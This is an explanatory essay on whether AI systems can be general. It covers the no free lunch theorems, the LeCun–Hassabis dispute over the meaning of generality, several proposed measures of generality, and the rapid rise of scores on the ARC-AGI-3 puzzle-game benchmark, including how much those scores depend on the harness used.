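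Suppose a shop receives only three emails, A, B and C, each of which is either a complaint or not. A learning program gets the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. There are eight ways to label the three emails. The table compares a program that gives C the same label as A with one that gives C the opposite label.

| A | B | C (hidden) | Guess: same as A | Guess: opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
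| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Both programs are right four times out of eight, and no other rule would do better. Once the labels of A and B are known, two possibilities remain, one with each label for C, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for larger problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. When every labelling counts equally, the labels a learner has seen give no evidence about the rest.

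A related theorem, which doesn't depend on counting all problems equally, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it will very probably do badly, even though another learner gets it perfectly right. So no learner can succeed at everything, though one might still succeed at everything people care about.

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely in the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats that assumption as a mathematical tool and concludes that a method does well only to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on. Scientists often choose between methods by testing each on data they have held back and keeping the best. If every problem counts equally, keeping the worst works just as well. Hardly anyone would do that, so scientists must be assuming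 something about which problems the world contains, although Wolpert says nobody has stated the assumption formally.

For search problems, such as finding the lowest point in a landscape, mathematicians know exactly when the theorem applies. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods perform equally well over a finite set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Shuffling the heights in a real landscape would turn its hills into random spikes, so a set of realistic landscapes would fail the condition. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

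### The case for specialising

In February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal for AI. In their view, people call human intelligence general because they define generality by what humans can do. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, so walking feels easier to them than chess, even though computers mastered chess first.

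Chess is also their main example of human limits. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, but ordinary computers easily beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people don't notice how bad humans are at it because they compare themselves with each other.

This is good evidence that human skill has limits, but weaker evidence about how broad it is. If Chollet is right, Carlsen's skill at chess is a sign of a more general ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that humans cannot adapt to a high level in many areas, which is true if the standard is the best possible machine. But by that standard, a system could learn every human job and still not count as general.

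Their second argument starts from the no free lunch theorem, under which no method is best for every problem. They conclude that AGI is unachievable if it is defined to cover all computable tasks. They make the same point in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

The energy argument is a separate one, and it assumes that effort devoted to one task does not help with the others. A developer with 1,000 units of training for 100 office tasks could give each task 10 units. But if all the tasks involve reading, putting 900 units into reading and one into each task might well give better results on all of them. Legg and Hutter's formula also does not require equal effort in every environment. The weights of all the environments add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments accounts for all but an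 arbitrarily small part of it.

The no free lunch theorem also applies to adaptation. Averaged over every possible labelling, a fast learner is no better than a slow one at predicting cases it hasn't seen. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by limiting their goal to tasks humans can do and other tasks that are useful. That is reasonable, but Ngo's definition of AGI is also limited to a wide range of tasks at human level, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer their goal to his.

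The argument from capacity is more practical. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. The model may be too small to learn all the tasks well, or training may push the same weights in opposite directions. For example, suppose one shop labels every email about a late parcel as a complaint and another never does. A model trained on both sets of labels without being told which shop each email came from will be wrong for at least one of the shops.

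Some large models reduce this conflict by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that specialisation is necessary. They expect that a system asked to fold laundry and predict protein structures would not match a specialist in protein structures, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. That exception matters because a single system with a protein part and a laundry part could still do both, and its users wouldn't necessarily care how it was organised inside.

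They also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, even in some simple formal settings, so there is no reason to expect a planner for arbitrary environments to need little computation. A specialist can avoid many hard cases by limiting the situations it has to handle. Worst-case intractability counts against a planner that always finds a good plan, but a general planner that fails on the hardest problems could still be useful on the rest.

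The authors propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how fast it learns, but leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They expect progress to come from a variety of designs, particularly ones that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world for planning. They acknowledge that the idea is close to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general.

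The proposal is more ambitious than the title suggests. Ngo's AGI only has to match humans, while this system has to be able to exceed them at everything they can do. It may have to train for each task first, but a system that can learn to do any human job better than a human is a very general learner in the ordinary sense.

### Hassabis's reply

LeCun had made the argument more bluntly two months earlier, when he said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion and that humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the public dispute that followed in December 2025. LeCun had long held this view. In an earlier talk, covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said that people never notice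 the problems they can't imagine.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system is one whose design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and AI foundation models to be approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He was more impressed that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

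In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused universal intelligence with the kind Hassabis describes, and say humans have neither. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People and language models can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. For example, a form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers. A rule that sorts the completed forms into two piles without any pattern takes one bit for each set, or about 137 gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters can memorise only about 3.6 gigabytes, so it couldn't hold most of these rules, and neither could a person. However, people probably have little use for rules without a pattern. A bank's rule for approving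 loans, for instance, has a pattern, and someone can usually write it down in a few pages.

Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because being able to run any program is different from being able to learn it. A new laptop can run a chess program if given one, but it won't learn chess on its own. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers are not strictly Turing-complete, even when they write out their reasoning step by step, because they can take only a limited amount of text into account. They do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some simple procedures that would generalise well. Hassabis did say "approximate", and any real computer has limited memory, but LeCun's side of the argument is about these limits.

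The invention of chess supports Hassabis's case for general intelligence better than Turing machines do. Evolution can't have prepared humans specifically for chess or aircraft design, so these achievements show an unusual ability to move beyond familiar tasks, though they don't show that this ability is unlimited.

### Whether real problems have enough in common

Even a modest kind of generality is possible only if real problems are less varied than the theorem allows. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they are, because real data is full of patterns and random data almost never is. At most one in 512 random strings of bits can be shortened by at least 10 bits, but Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. A single learner that can represent many kinds of rule but prefers simple ones could therefore do well on a wide range of real problems.

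In one experiment, researchers turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into a small image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but a pixel's position in these images carried no information. The networks still predicted new cases well, and the researchers could explain most of this success by the networks' bias towards simple rules.

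The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to sequences that needed long ones. Larger versions of the model preferred short formulas more strongly. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also favoured simple, repetitive sequences, so the preference comes partly from the design of the network.

The mathematical link between simplicity and prediction is a bound on the error:

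error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the program for the learned rule, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples and δ at 1%, a 1,000-bit rule will do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a 100,000-bit rule, the bound is about 59 points, which is useless for a yes-or-no question because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

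In classical learning theory, a learner provably generalises if it chooses from a sufficiently limited set of rules, such as straight lines. Newer accounts instead hold that a network generalises because it chooses a simple rule from an enormous set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues against these accounts that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule to good predictions, and that calling a rule simple relies on an unstated assumption about the world.

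The bound doesn't remove that assumption. It holds for any programming language chosen before seeing the data, including one that gives very short programs to bizarre rules. In any of these languages, a short program that fits the data is reassuring, but nothing guarantees that one exists. Wolpert makes a similar complaint about earlier attempts to refute no free lunch with Kolmogorov complexity, which he thinks just assume that some problems are more likely than others. Even if real problems aren't all equally likely, that doesn't tell us which learner to use.

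Goldblum and colleagues tested their assumption on real datasets and found that networks designed for one kind of data also worked on others. Their sample may be biased, though, because people tend to collect and publish data when they expect it to contain a pattern. Public datasets are therefore probably more orderly than the world as a whole.

A general learner is also very different from a general system. The photograph networks trained on each table before making predictions about it, which in Ngo's terms is the task-based approach with a reusable tool. This shows that developers don't need to invent a new method for every task, but it doesn't show that a model trained on airline delays could predict clicks without further training. The experiments with number sequences come closer to the generalisation-based approach, because nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to continue them.

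### How much of the dispute is about words

Nothing can be fully general if that means succeeding at every possible task, so the spectrum has no natural far end. Hassabis agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that finite systems have to specialise, and they agree with him that humans can learn an impressive range of things. They mostly disagree about whether to call that range "general". How general a system is depends on which tasks count and how much each one matters, so two people with different lists could rank the same systems differently.

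Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a term matters when it names a whole field's goal. If researchers believe that humans are fully general, they may settle for imitating humans and neglect useful tasks that humans are bad at. This warning is sensible, but researchers can heed it and still aim for breadth.

The disagreement is partly about words, but whether one broad system can match a collection of specialists with the same resources is a substantive question. The answer depends on how much useful structure the tasks share and how badly they interfere with each other, which can't be determined from the no free lunch theorems. The two sides are closer than their language suggests on what to look for in an intelligent system. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun says real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training,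 which is very nearly Ngo's description of generalisation.

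## How can generality be measured?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on the subject, pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

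Researchers have proposed many ways to measure generality. Some grade a system by the tasks it can do. Others look at how much it needs in order to learn something new, which is closest to Ngo's distinction, or at how evenly it performs across tasks. A third group compares the scores of many systems and checks whether a single ability could explain them.

### Graded scales

On Google DeepMind's scale, a system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore rated ChatGPT "emerging" in 2023, although they judged it "competent" at short essays and simple programming. They think most people have used "AGI" to mean the competent level, at which a general system matches the median skilled adult. Reaching that level does not require the ability to do physical tasks.

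The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. This matters because few people know Finnish, for instance, so a program with a vocabulary of a dozen Finnish words could translate the language better than the average adult.

The weak point is the phrase "most tasks". A system that reaches the median on 55 of 100 tasks is competent, but it loses that rating if someone replaces six of those 55 with tasks it fails. Morris and colleagues accept that clear ratings would need a standard set of tests, which they did not provide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, adds that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

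The scale also has five levels of performance above zero but only two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general". Zhang and colleagues insert a "broad" column between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the DeepMind levels a valuable starting point but stress that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasts of an agent's impact need to take the degree into account. They propose five grades:

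| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related areas | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different areas | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most areas of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

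These grades fit the idea of a spectrum better, though the steps between them are still large. ChatGPT-3.5 and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that can operate a computer came out almost two years apart, yet both are graded G.3. Only the definition of G.1 mentions transfer, so an agent could earn any higher grade if its developers trained it on enough tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures generality as a percentage instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It weights each ability at 10% and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people.

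| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

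Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed these scores in August 2026. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since GPT-5, so the best current systems would probably score well above 57%.

The total can hide a serious weakness. A system that can't store new memories could still score 90%. If the researchers had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. Neither rule is obviously right, because an assistant that forgets everything overnight is still useful but would be a poor employee.

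The individual rows are more helpful for placing a system on the spectrum. About half of GPT-5's points come from knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, which a developer can improve by adding material on those subjects. But Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as solving new problems that learned habits alone can't handle. Its rise from 0% to 7% is therefore the best sign of generalisation in the table, as long as the problems were new to GPT-5.

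Burnell and colleagues would score a system separately on each of their ten faculties instead of giving it a single total. Each score would be the percentage of people the system outperforms, based on a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. So far they have drawn such profiles only for hypothetical systems. They found that existing tests leave large gaps in attention, social cognition and learning. The gap in learning is a particular problem for studying generalisation.

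They also recommend testing the whole system, including its harness, the software that feeds a model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on a test made of unfamiliar games. A grade therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

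### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some of the notation, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

The average also covers the different courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill level. The other three terms are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough.

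- **Difficulty** is the share of that program which the training examples don't give away. Suppose the shop's old emails all came from angry customers who used the word "complaint". The shortest rule that sorts them is to look for that word, which is little help with a politely worded complaint, so the difficulty is high. If the old emails were just like the new ones, it would be close to zero.
- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the program that the system already contains when it starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system loses nothing by also knowing the capital of Peru.
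- **Experience** is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. If it fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, the information counts again, so this term can exceed 1.

Three hypothetical programs learn to sort complaints equally well, a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Each program's score is that difficulty divided by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. The first starts with a tenth of the solution and takes in another 0.4 from examples, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second starts with the same knowledge but needs so much repetition that its experience adds up to 2.4, so it scores 0.2. The third starts with nine-tenths of the solution, written in by engineers, and needs only 0.1 from examples. It scores 0.5, less than the first program, even though it learned from the fewest examples.

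This measure is closer to Ngo's distinction than any of the graded scales. Heavy training on a task increases the denominator, so a system can't get a high score through practice alone. However, nobody can calculate the terms exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. The result also depends on which tasks go into the average.

Practical tests have to use a substitute for Chollet's formula. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, counts the actions a system takes in each unfamiliar game, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The action count is a reasonable stand-in for experience during the test, but it leaves out prior knowledge. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the web, and perhaps on similar games. To apply Chollet's formula,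 someone would have to work out how much of the solution the model already had before the test.

### Evenness up to a level of difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues separated how general a system is from how capable it is in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). Any system with limited resources will fail once tasks become hard enough. By their measure, a system is more general if it handles nearly all tasks up to that difficulty, and less general if it succeeds on some hard tasks while failing on easy ones.

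Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. Then:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The square root measures how gradually the curve falls. It is zero if the system gets everything right up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and it grows as successes and failures mix over a wider range of difficulties.

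For example, suppose system A does every task up to difficulty 4, half the tasks between 4 and 6, and none beyond that. System B does half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5, but A's generality is 1 and B's is 0.2. System B could be a program that does every text task but can't read images.

A system that does all the easy tasks and none of the others can score very high on this measure without being very capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that generality and capability do not always go together. Unlike the statistical studies below, the measure can also describe a single system without comparing it with others.

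A system's generality score depends heavily on how researchers rank the difficulty of tasks. If they rank tasks by how many people fail them, chess comes out harder than walking across a room, and a machine that is better at chess than at walking will look less general than it would on a ranking made for machines. The score also doesn't account for how a system learned. A model trained thoroughly on every task in the test, up to a certain difficulty, would get a nearly perfect score.

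### One factor or several

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people. To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker.

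The shares for AI are mostly higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores taken on 6 July 2026 from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The main sample had 96 entries, some of them the same model with different settings, and 12 benchmarks covering science, programming, following instructions and imitations of paid work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 79%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. These scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

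Because this pattern is so strong, a model's scores are easy to predict. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 163 tasks, leaving models built for long reasoning out of the main analysis. Their method used a new model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The predictions were more accurate when the method used several dimensions of ability rather than one. The 112 tasks were new to the prediction method, but the language models may well have been trained on them.

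Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was small enough that the true effect could be zero.

Other results point to more than one dimension. Of two earlier studies that Zhu reviews, one found three factors in 29 models and the other found eight in 60 models. The studies used different tests, and the count also depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to keep. Zhu's own statistical rule kept only one. Yet three factors predicted the paid-work benchmarks slightly better than one overall average did, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 77%. That advantage disappeared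 with a different type of prediction method, so it is suggestive at best.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave some tests that psychologists use on patients to at most ten models. The models' combined results closely followed their average on standard benchmarks. The exception was a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Scores on it had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). With so few models this could be chance, but it suggests that a factor taken from mostly written tests may not extend to visual ones.

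Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among those from the middle of 2024, and 64% among those released after that. Krakauer's explanation is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. But the fall to 64% is weak evidence of specialisation, because the last group contains only four models, and with so few, even random scores would give the first component a large share. The strongest models had also nearly reached the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to analyse.

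Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the index and calls the second dimension "Claudiness". The first component accounted for about half of the variation, less than in the leaderboard studies, possibly because the benchmarks are more varied or because the analysts had to estimate many missing scores.

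Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the other end. The component was only borderline significant, but it matched what people generally took to be Anthropic's priorities.

A general factor describes a group of systems and doesn't show that any one of them is general. If someone tested chess engines ranging from terrible to superb on openings, tactics and endgames, a single factor would explain most of the variation in scores, even though every engine can only play chess. Krakauer similarly distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical summary of test scores from general intelligence as a real capacity that causes them. Psychologists have argued for a century about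 whether such a capacity exists. In AI, a general factor could also arise because developers know the tests and work to improve the scores, an explanation that hardly applies to people.

### Rising scores without transfer

Suppose ten companies each release one model a year for five years and test it on ten subjects, from tax law to Spanish. Every year they buy new practice material for all ten subjects, which raises the average score in each by 15 points, from 20% in the first year to 80% in the fifth. Practising one subject doesn't improve scores in any other. The material varies in quality, so each score also differs from the average by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

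The yearly increase contributes a variance of 450 to each subject's scores, because the variance of the numbers 0 to 4 is 2, and 15² × 2 = 450. The random part adds 12², or 144. Since only the yearly increase is common to all the subjects, the correlation between any two of them is about 450/(450 + 144), or 0.76. With ten equally correlated tests, the first component accounts for 0.76 + 0.24/10, or about 78% of the variation. This is very close to the real figures, even though no skill has transferred.

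Now suppose that, instead of buying practice material for particular subjects, the companies improve one general skill on which all ten subjects depend. This raises every score by 15 points a year, with the same random variation as before. The correlations and the 78% don't change. Any analysis that uses only these scores must therefore give the same answer in both cases, even though the first set of models has pure coverage and the second generalises completely.

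Adjusting for release date helps less than it seems to. In the coverage example, the adjustment would remove everything the subjects have in common, so no component would explain much more than about 10% of the variation. In the real data, the first component still explained about 60% after Zhu's adjustment, so the simplest version of the example is wrong. But companies also have different budgets. If richer companies buy more practice material for every subject, and this creates differences between companies' scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the first component in the example still explains about 65% after the adjustment.

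Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "contingent" and "deep" worlds. In the contingent world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each because customers want them all. In the deep world, one underlying ability improves everything. Epoch AI agrees that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

The difference shows up on a test that nobody prepared the models for. In the example, suppose researchers invent an eleventh subject and give it to all the models, including the old ones. The average scores depend on how much of the progress in the other ten subjects carries over:

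| Year of release | Ten familiar subjects | New subject, nothing carries over | New subject, half carries over | New subject, everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 20% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 20% | 42.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The middle case is the most realistic, and it would place the models between the two ends of Ngo's spectrum. As a test, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that tests attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the well-known tests of novelty would make models look less general than they are.

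Developers could settle more of the question because they control the training. They could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises accounting. If only that copy improves at law, the accounting practice caused the improvement, which is what transfer means. Developers could also remove the practice material for one test and measure how far the score falls. Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiments were a small version of this, since the researchers chose the training problems and knew how the test problems differed from them. Repeating this for hundreds of skills in the largest models would be very expensive, and companies have little reason to publish the results.

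Without such experiments, how companies spend money offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI regards as slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to pay for each industry separately if one general ability covered them all. But a company might also buy this data because it improves many other skills, so the spending doesn't show how much skill transfers.

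Training on more tasks may also be enough to keep every score rising for a long time. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train on, but if progress depends on this training, they have to pay for every improvement on every test. Broad progress would then last only as long as the investment, whereas models that generalise would keep getting better at tasks nobody had paid to train them on.

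## How well do current AI systems handle tasks they were not trained on?

The best AI systems can now learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. In March 2026, no leading model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of such games. By November, one had scored 100%. This is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they learned in training, but the scores depend heavily on the harness (the software that connects the model to the game), and the games are much tidier than most work. Studies of what models gain from extra training in mathematics or logic have had more mixed results.

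### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. In its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. Each turn, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

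The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to make the games new. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

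To calibrate the test, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this threshold, not that every person can solve them all. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 more are for an annual contest.

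The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human number of actions for a level is the median among the testers who completed it. If it is 20, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 80 scores about 6%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more because they combine everything the player has learned so far. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an AI that completes only the first three, using twice the human number of actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between them.

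### From below 1% to 100%

The table tracks some of the best scores by commercial models on the private games, using figures from the *ARC-AGI-3* report, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry notes forward. The provider's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize began reporting scores from both harnesses in September.

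| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved. But with its provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still sees wasteful exploration in brute-force programs, but the leading models are more all-or-nothing. Once they work out the rules of a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

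Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In one game with moving parts of adjustable length, it invented a shorthand for the parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened. This looks like building a model of an unfamiliar, though small, world.

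A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get, because the human median leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they finished.

The scoring rule exaggerates how sudden the progress was. A model that needs six times as many actions as a human on a level scores zero, because ARC Prize stops it before it finishes. If its successor needs only twice as many, it scores 25%, and halving that number again raises the score to 100%. Steady improvement looked sudden with the ten-digit answers for the same reason. But the scoring rule can't explain why models went from finishing almost no levels in March to finishing nearly all of them six months later.

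### Why the harness matters so much

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the poor performance to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

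OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs on private games later supported the same conclusion. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7%, even with the extra reasoning turned off. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixed the two harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

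The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if their developers didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. That seems fair, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and that wouldn't count as help with the test.

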